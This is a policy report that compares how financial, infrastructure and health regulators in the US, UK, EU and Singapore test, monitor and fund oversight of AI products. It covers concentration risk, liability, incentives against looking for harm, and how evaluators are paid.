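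State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has gone further than the federal agencies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. A small bank could therefore face more detailed questions about its loan assistant from state regulators than from federal ones. State attorneys general also want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' exclusion of agentic AI from their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

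### AI Live Testing in the UK

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI rather than write new ones. To find out how those rules work in practice, it set up AI Live Testing, in which firms test AI products in real conditions with the regulator's support. AI Live Testing is finance's closest equivalent to the MHRA's AI Airlock.

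The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme is for mature proofs of concept that firms can test in a controlled market environment and intend to launch soon (*AI Live Testing now open for applications*, 2026). Firms at an earlier stage can use a separate programme, the Supercharged Sandbox. Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI testing, is the FCA's technical partner.

| | First group | Second group |
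|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |

According to the FCA (2026), the second group uses AI to support investment choices, explain credit scores, make payments through AI agents, detect money laundering and check customers' identities. Some products use agents or small language models, and others combine neural networks with explicit rules. The mix is useful because a method that works for checking identities may fail for an agent that spends a customer's money.

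The firms and the FCA work on risk management and on how to monitor a product in live use. The announcement does not say what each firm measures, how many customers are involved or what error rate would stop a test. A sensible test of the credit score product would compare a random sample of its explanations with the customers' credit files, then check whether customers who followed the advice had better scores some months later. A competent reader could do the first check in a few weeks, but the second would give better evidence of whether the product is worth having.

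The second group's tests run from April to the end of 2026. That is long enough to catch an agent that pays the wrong person, since the customer will complain, but much too short to find out whether somebody made a poor pension choice, which may not become apparent for twenty years. For investments, the FCA will have to judge the quality of the advice rather than its results, much as the doctors in the first Penda study judged notes.

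The FCA hopes to learn how AI could change financial markets and to use that knowledge in its future approach. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice that draw on AI Live Testing and ordinary supervision. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) adds the FCA's expectations for agentic products and is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The evaluation of AI Live Testing is due in the first quarter of 2027.

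Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests made any product safer. The results will come from volunteers, as in AI Airlock, so they may not hold for less careful firms. Other firms could use the evaluation as a baseline if it includes error rates and explains what firms changed because of them, but a collection of success stories would be much less useful.

Much less evidence has been published in finance than in health, where Stanford has counted unsupported claims in hundreds of summaries and the second Penda trial followed up thousands of patients by phone. Banks seldom publish how often a model misreads a customer's file, and US rules keep examiners' findings about individual banks confidential. Secrecy helps prevent the bank runs that a bad report could start, but it also stops a bank from learning from the mistakes of another that bought the same loan assistant earlier.

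### Singapore's guidelines

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes that these forms include generative AI and agents, which the US guidance leaves out.

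The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects financial institutions to make someone clearly accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and manage the risks of other companies' AI, all in proportion to the danger (Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026)). A bank remains accountable for AI that a third party develops, operates or provides, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

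| | US federal guidance | UK (FCA) | Singapore (MAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Excluded | Existing rules apply; firms can join live tests | Included |
| Status | Not enforceable | Rules are binding, live testing is voluntary | Supervisory expectations |
| Next step | Request for information | Evaluation report, early 2027 | Takes effect in October 2027 and October 2028 |

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects firms to meet its guidelines on AI oversight and risk management systems from October 2027, but gives them until October 2028 to meet those on life-cycle controls and staff skills. A bank could therefore have a complete AI policy for a year before MAS expects it to have the matching checks on a model in use. Firms can consult a handbook with case studies, which a consortium that included 24 banks, insurers and other companies produced in March 2026. *MAS rolls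 out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need more guidance.

The argument for holding a bank accountable for a model it cannot inspect is that somebody has to be responsible to the customer, and the bank chose the product. Accountability may also change what developers offer, because a developer would find it harder to refuse a request for notice of updates from every financial institution in Singapore than from one bank. It may still be unfair to a small insurer with no bargaining power.

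### Concentration risk

All these rules focus on how each firm manages its own models. They do much less to address concentration risk, which arises when many firms depend on one supplier and can fail together. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of developing a serious fault in any month, and that ten banks use that model or a similar one.

| In one month | Ten unrelated models | One shared model |
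|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one bank is affected | 18% | 2% |
| Chance that three or more are affected | About 0.09% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | Practically zero | 2% |

For each bank, the risk is the same in both columns. Sharing a model makes it less likely that at least one bank has a problem in a given month. But when the shared model fails, it fails at all ten banks at once, and a customer refused by one cannot go to another. A bank managing only its own risk has no reason to prefer the first column, so a supervisor has to watch the whole market.

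The real figures lie somewhere between those in the columns, because banks add their own instructions and checks. The design effect used earlier for repeated answers applies here too. If faults at different banks have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of affected banks is 1 + 9ρ times what it would be with unrelated models. Even a correlation of 0.3 would make the variance 3.7 times as large.

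Silent errors are harder to manage than sudden failures. If the developer's servers go down, every bank using the model knows within minutes and can have loan officers read the documents themselves, provided it still employs enough of them. But suppose an update makes loan assistants at ten banks overlook a popular kind of short-term debt. Each bank would see slightly more defaults a year later and might blame the economy. A supervisor that knew which bank used which model could notice that the affected banks all used the same one.

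The Federal Reserve and its partners ask banks to consider risks from shared data, assumptions and methods, but only within a single bank. Using a second model as a backup would help, though the bank has to validate and maintain both, and a backup from a similar developer may have the same fault. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because the central banks fear that AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had thought.

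### Rules that could reach the developer

Two laws let financial regulators examine a bank's suppliers as well as the bank itself. One is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. Supervisors could use these registers to see which banks depend on which suppliers. DORA also requires certain terms in those contracts, including rights to inspect and audit the supplier when the service supports a critical function. A model supplied over the internet would probably count as a digital service, so a European bank already has a legal reason to demand better terms for its loan assistant.

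DORA also allows the EU's financial authorities to name "critical" suppliers and oversee them directly. To decide which suppliers are critical, they consider how many firms depend on a supplier, what the firms use it for, and how easily they could replace it. The authority overseeing a supplier can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. It can also impose daily penalties if the supplier refuses to cooperate with its investigations.

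The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Some companies that develop models therefore came under DORA oversight, but as cloud providers. If a bank used Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud, the overseer could ask Amazon how it would recover from an outage, but would have no direct power to ask Anthropic why an update made the model miss debts.

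Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators can then make rules for the supplier and require tests and incident reports. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had designated no suppliers, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud providers the sector depends on.

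Designating a leading AI developer under either law would be worthwhile, mainly as protection against outages and cyberattacks. It would do less about wrong answers, because both laws are about resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running and recovers quickly. A model that is always online can still overlook the same kind of debt in every loan application. Regulators could argue that a harmful update is an incident affecting the integrity of a service, but that would stretch rules written for broken servers and stolen data.

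### Why operators cannot test on live equipment

Electricity, water and transport companies use operational technology, the hardware and software that controls physical equipment such as circuit breakers, pumps and signals. A model's mistake in controlling this equipment can cause damage within seconds, whereas a hospital can hold back a faulty draft until a doctor has read it. For example, if a model closes a valve on a large water main too quickly, the pressure surge can burst the pipe and cut off water to everyone downstream. Operators also cannot deliberately create the conditions that matter most for testing a model, such as a citywide blackout.

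In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in Australia, Britain and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. A link that lets a model send commands to a pump could also let an attacker do so. An operator can reduce this risk by sending data to the model without letting the model send anything back.

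**Simulation** comes first. The model receives readings from a simulated water network and proposes an action, and the simulator calculates how the network would respond. Engineers can simulate the same burst pipe a thousand times in different weather. Sometimes they connect real controllers to the simulator, which reveals timing faults that software alone would miss. The simulator contains only the problems its designers thought of, so it may omit others, such as a sensor that freezes in winter and keeps reporting the previous day's pressure.

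**Running in parallel** means giving the model live readings and recording what it would do, without connecting it to the controls. Engineers then compare its proposals with what the operators did. Suppose a plant has six serious events a year. A model that misses one in five would still have a 26% chance of catching all six, so a perfect year is weak evidence that the model is reliable. And when the model disagrees with the operator, nobody knows what its action would have led to. Replaying the event in the simulator is probably the best way to estimate that. Parallel running also cannot show how operators behave once they see the model's advice, and people's responses to advice mattered a great deal in the Kenyan clinics.

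**Manual fallback** limits the damage when other checks miss something. Operators need a way to disconnect the model and run the equipment themselves, and they need practice, because skills fade when software does the work. A drill can measure how long staff take to notice a fault and take over. If they take 15 minutes to notice a failed pump and another 20 to take over, and a tank would overflow 40 minutes after the failure, they have five minutes to spare. Mechanical protection that works without software, such as a pressure relief valve, should remain in place whatever the model does.

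### What operators have published

Evidence about AI is even more limited in infrastructure than in finance, and little of it concerns general-purpose models. The AI safety institutes' cyber tests do not make up for this lack, and operators have reasons not to disclose weaknesses in their own systems. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious disruptions may produce some data once it takes practical effect.

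One of the better-documented deployments is the AI that controls cooling in Google's data centres, which Google and its subsidiary DeepMind described in 2018. The system was specialised, not a language model, but the way they introduced it would also suit a language model. At first it only made recommendations, and human operators decided whether to carry them out. A later version read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose the settings itself. The data centre's own control software then checked each instruction against fixed safety limits. Operators could take back control at any time, with ordinary rules ready to run the cooling in the AI's place.

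Google, which built the system and owned the buildings, reported average energy savings of about 30% after some months. That figure doesn't show how often the safety limits blocked a bad instruction, which is mainly what a water company would want to know. Operators also have some time to correct a cooling error because buildings warm up slowly, but they have little chance to intervene in a power grid, which can fail in seconds.

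Infrastructure operators have so far adopted language models more cautiously. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California, uses a generative AI product from Atomic Canyon to help staff search technical documents, but it does not run the reactor. This is a sensible first use, though a search tool can still cause harm if it shows an engineer a procedure that the plant has replaced. The plant could measure how often that happens by comparing the tool's answers with its register of current documents, which would not involve the reactor controls.

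## Who is responsible, who pays and who has the skills

A nuclear plant can check its search tool without outside help. But when a hospital's AI discharge assistant starts to omit allergies, no single organisation has the patients' files, access to the model's internals and the authority to order a repair.

| Organisation | What it can do about the omissions | Where it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Test the model, which it may already know well | It has no authority over hospitals or the products they buy |
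| Health regulator | Order a medical device off the market | It sees little of the underlying model, and the assistant may not be a device |
| Hospital | Spot the harm and switch the assistant off | It cannot find out why the omissions began |
| Software company | Change the instructions and filters | It relies on the developer for news of updates and on the hospital for news of harm |
| Developer | Restore the previous model | It may never hear about the omissions |

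All five can do their own jobs properly while the omissions continue for months. The interim head of HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that managing AI's effects on safety "is not the responsibility of any one organisation". That is true, but it also explains how a fault can end up with nobody responsible for dealing with it. HSSIB has begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals, which may show how well such responsibilities work in practice.

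### What practitioners told NIST

For NIST's monitoring report, Rao and colleagues asked people in the field what makes monitoring difficult. They held one workshop for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and another for 157 people. They report that about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. Their list of departments at the federal workshop includes health and homeland security but no bank supervisor.

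Participants in the smaller workshops discussed six open questions, including one about critical barriers. At the large workshop, participants wrote their answers in shared documents. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the 87 papers by theme, and found five groups of obstacles that affect every kind of monitoring.

| Group | What it could mean for the discharge assistant |
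|---|---|
| Trusted methods and tools | No standard defines an omission, so each hospital writes its own definition |
| Visibility and transparency | The hospital cannot see which model wrote a draft |
| Pace of change | A new version arrives before anyone has finished checking the last |
| Incentives and organisational culture | The supplier gains little by publishing its error rate |
| Resource requirements | Nobody has time to read a weekly sample of drafts |

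Several of the participants' complaints were about incentives. One said that customers have no reason to pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they want it. Others described a "move fast and break things" attitude even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, and a lack of incentives to report incidents. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, if a hospital judged its supplier only by the number of omitted allergies, the supplier could list every allergy the patient had ever mentioned, making the dangerous one hard to find.

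Administrative burden also slows people who want to monitor models. One participant said that it can take months for an organisation to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on human research subjects, or for a new employee to start. By then the supplier may have replaced the model. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that standards written today will probably be inadequate within a year.

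Participants found monitoring expensive, especially for agents that work on long tasks and for methods that need a person to check the output. One said that either monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical or companies must be willing to pay more for it. The team cites a prediction that developers of agents may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning slightly weaker models or higher running costs, to keep behaviour that people can follow.

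Funding for evaluation helps only if there are qualified people to hire. Participants had trouble recruiting experts and training existing staff, and one warned that an organisation without enough expertise risks "blind spots and overconfidence". NIST may have the same problem, since four of the report's eight authors had left by the time it was published, although the report gives no reason.

The inquiry collected opinions and did not measure how often each obstacle occurs. About 84 of the 157 people at the large workshop described themselves as academic researchers, compared with about 42 from organisations that deploy or distribute AI, though people could choose more than one role. Hospital managers might have talked more about staff time and less about access to models. The five groups of obstacles are a good list of things to investigate, but governments cannot use them to decide which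 obstacle to remove first.

### What the UK survey found

Britain's National Commission asked the public and the health sector for their views over about six weeks, ending on 2 February 2026. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises the 761 responses. About two-thirds came from individuals, mostly patients, members of the public and health professionals; the rest came from organisations.

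According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 73% of respondents thought the current rules were insufficient for safety and performance, and 65% thought the same of post-market surveillance. Among the patients and members of the public who responded, 35% wanted a complete overhaul of the rules.

Respondents chose to take part and could skip any question, so the percentages do not describe the British public or the health service. If half of all interested people thought the rules were insufficient, and they were three times as likely to respond as the other half, 75% of respondents would say the rules were insufficient. More responses would not correct this error.

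In each main group, between 61% and 68% of respondents were dissatisfied with post-market surveillance, including companies, which might be expected to prefer less of it. But the groups probably wanted different changes, since 77% of patients and members of the public thought the rules as a whole were too loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought they were too restrictive. Companies may be dissatisfied with surveillance because the guidance is unclear, while patients may be dissatisfied because nobody seems to be doing it.

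Respondents also disagreed about who should pay when AI contributes to harm. Some chose the professional who used it, some the hospital and some the manufacturer. Three-quarters of patients and members of the public thought existing liability law was unfit for AI, while 62% of industry respondents thought it worked in most cases but left gaps.

The missed allergy falls into one of those gaps. The doctor signed the summary, the hospital gave the doctor too little time to read it, the software company wrote the instructions and the developer changed the model. Browne Jacobson reports that an expert group chaired by one of England's most senior judges is preparing a legal statement on liability for AI harms. The group has already confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a court would have to divide the blame among people and organisations.

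### Why a company may prefer not to look

A company that looks for harm from its product may find evidence that patients can use against it in court. Suppose the discharge assistant's maker could follow up 3,000 patients for £100,000. There is a 20% chance that the assistant has a serious fault. The study would reveal it, and the company would then pay £1 million for repairs and compensation. If the company doesn't do the study, patients connect the harm to the assistant only 5% of the time.

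| | Cost of the study | Expected cost of the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company looks | £100,000 | 20% × £1 million = £200,000 | £300,000 |
| The company does not look | £0 | 20% × 5% × £1 million = £10,000 | £10,000 |

These figures are invented, but the gap would remain under many other assumptions, because the company pays for the search while patients get most of the benefit. Publishing the results makes the company's position worse, because rivals that use the same model can fix their own products for free, and their salespeople can show the study to the company's customers.

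The calculation changes if the law punishes companies for not looking. In this example, the expected penalty would have to exceed £290,000. If the regulator caught only half of the companies that failed to look, the fine would have to exceed £580,000. The problem is probably worst for products outside device law, because that law does not oblige their makers to collect safety data. A court might also find a company negligent for failing to look, but a patient would have to suspect the assistant before suing.

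The evidence that companies reason this way is mostly indirect. Rao and colleagues cite legal exposure and trade secrets as reasons for developers' secrecy, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said in 2024 that evaluations did not always change what companies did or released. Stanford, however, published the error counts for its own product. A university hospital has less to lose from such figures than a company that sells summaries, so hospitals may be more likely than suppliers to publish unfavourable results.

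### Budgets and staff

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more money than its American counterpart. DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, plans to give AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff.

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the US think tank IFP. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the centre, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to establish CAISI in law, says it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The president's science adviser agreed in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources,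 FedScoop (2026) reports.

A large increase looks unlikely while NIST itself faces cuts. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts its laboratory funding at $843.9 million for 2026, and the administration and the House have both proposed cutting it by about 14% for 2027.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that its director resigned in July 2026 after three months and the head of NIST took over temporarily. In November, CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues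 that a basis in law would help protect the centre from political influence and might attract staff. For a hospital, the end of publication matters more than who receives the reports, because the hospital cannot use unpublished results.

Health regulators have larger staffs, but most of their work does not involve language models. In March 2025 the US health department announced about 3,500 job cuts at the FDA but promised to spare drug and device reviewers. Even a fully staffed review office may have few people who can tell whether an error comes from the model or from the software around it.

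Evaluation is hardest for small hospitals, because they need to do almost as much checking as large ones. Reading 100 summaries a week at three minutes each takes five hours. Those 100 summaries are 7% of the weekly output at a hospital that produces 200 a day and 71% at one that produces 20, so the smaller hospital spends ten times as much staff time per summary it produces. Small hospitals are also less likely to employ the data scientist and IT specialist who would work out what an alarm means.

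### Contracts that divide the duties

The UK Commission recommends contracts that make a specific party responsible for each promise about risk controls. If a software company agreed to tell a hospital about updates and did not, the hospital would have a claim against the company.

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the model's developer is usually not one of them. If the developer gives the software company five days' notice of an update, the software company cannot honestly promise the hospital thirty days' notice. It would first need the developer to promise it at least thirty days, and a small software company may not get that promise.

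Suppliers can also use contracts to limit what they owe. Suppose the software company charges £100,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees. If an omitted allergy leads to a £1 million claim, the hospital may have to pay the other £900,000. A large hospital group can negotiate a higher cap, but a small hospital will probably accept the one it is offered. Standard terms for the whole health service would therefore help small hospitals most.

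The patient signs neither contract. HTN reports that the Commission wants the UK health department to bring healthcare organisations together to ensure patients can obtain redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. Without this, a patient could wait years for compensation while two companies argue over a clause.

### Levies on developers

Financial regulators such as Britain's FCA have long been funded by fees from the firms they regulate, and the US FDA charges companies for reviewing drugs and devices. Neither the NIST report nor the summary of the UK survey proposes a similar levy on AI developers. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on a developer with $10 billion in annual sales would raise $10 million, as much as Congress gave CAISI for 2026.

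A levy would make the companies that profit from general-purpose models pay for some of the checking that hospitals do now. It would also provide steadier funding than a yearly appropriation, so it would be easier to hire people for more than a year or two.

A regulator funded by a levy on developers' sales comes to depend on the companies it regulates. A developer could threaten to leave the country, which would deprive the regulator of income as well as a model to test. Parliament or Congress could reduce this danger by fixing the rate in law, so that the regulator earned the same whatever it found. The levy would be harder to apply to open-weight models. A Chinese developer that gives its model away may have no sales in Britain to tax, even if dozens of British hospitals run the model. A charge on products built with the model would cover those uses, but the software companies would probably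 pass the cost on to the hospitals.

### Shared monitoring services

The MHRA reports that some respondents to the UK survey asked for a national reporting system that could recognise patterns across hospitals. A shared monitoring service would apply the same idea to routine checks as well as incident reports.

Suppose ten small hospitals use the same assistant and each spends half an hour a week checking ten drafts. Together they check 100 a week, enough for the control chart described earlier to detect a doubling of omissions in about six weeks. A hospital using only its own ten drafts would need more than a year. The ten hospitals could also share a data scientist, whom none could afford alone.

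Pooling works only for faults that affect most of the hospitals, such as a bad model update. If one hospital's connection to its allergy list fails and its omissions double, the expected number in the pooled sample rises only from 2 to 2.2 per 100, which the chart would almost never detect. So each hospital still has to test its own data connections. This costs less than reading drafts because software can do most of the testing.

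### Accredited evaluators and the question of who pays them

A hospital without its own experts could use a report from a private testing firm. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested certification schemes for such firms in 2024, and Brundage's team, the Federation of American Scientists, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri have since proposed some form of accreditation. Accreditation would show buyers which firms are competent, but a firm paid by the company it evaluates would still have a conflict of interest.

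The conflict can mislead buyers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose the discharge assistant omits too many allergies, but each test has a 20% chance of passing it by luck. If the company hires three firms to test it independently and publishes only the best result, its chance of getting at least one pass is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Accreditation cannot prevent this, because all three firms did their work properly. To prevent it, companies would have to register each test before it starts, as drug companies do with many clinical trials, and publish every result.

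Evidence from pollution inspection suggests that who pays inspectors affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with firms that inspect factories for pollution. Normally the factory chose and paid its inspector, and inspectors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned inspectors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those inspectors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

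A similar scheme for AI products could combine a levy with accreditation. Developers and software companies would pay into a fund, and the regulator would randomly assign an accredited firm to test each product. Rechecking would be harder than at a factory, because a second firm could confirm the first firm's result only if the supplier kept the same version of the model running. Random assignment could also send a firm that knows banking to test a hospital product, so the regulator would need a separate list of firms for each sector.

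### Agreements between institutes and sector regulators

The Ada Lovelace Institute also recommended tests tailored to particular regulators' needs, and asked regulators to say clearly what they want to learn from them. AISI and the MHRA could do this through a formal agreement. The MHRA could supply anonymised examples of harmful omissions, and AISI's engineers could turn them into a test that the MHRA runs after each model update. CAISI's agreement to help the US government's purchasing agency evaluate AI shows that an institute can work with a body outside its own field.

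Staffing limits how much AISI can help regulators. If it lent ten engineers to the MHRA, it would give up as much as a tenth of its technical staff, and bank and energy regulators might ask for the same. Training the regulators' own employees would take longer but would leave AISI's engineers free to work on severe misuse.

Access is a more serious problem, because AISI relies on developers' goodwill to test unreleased models. If a developer thought that AISI's findings could lead the MHRA to withdraw a product, it might share less. To avoid this, the agreement could cover test methods and training but exclude developers' confidential results. The MHRA would then test medical products under its own powers, and developers would have no new reason to deny AISI access.
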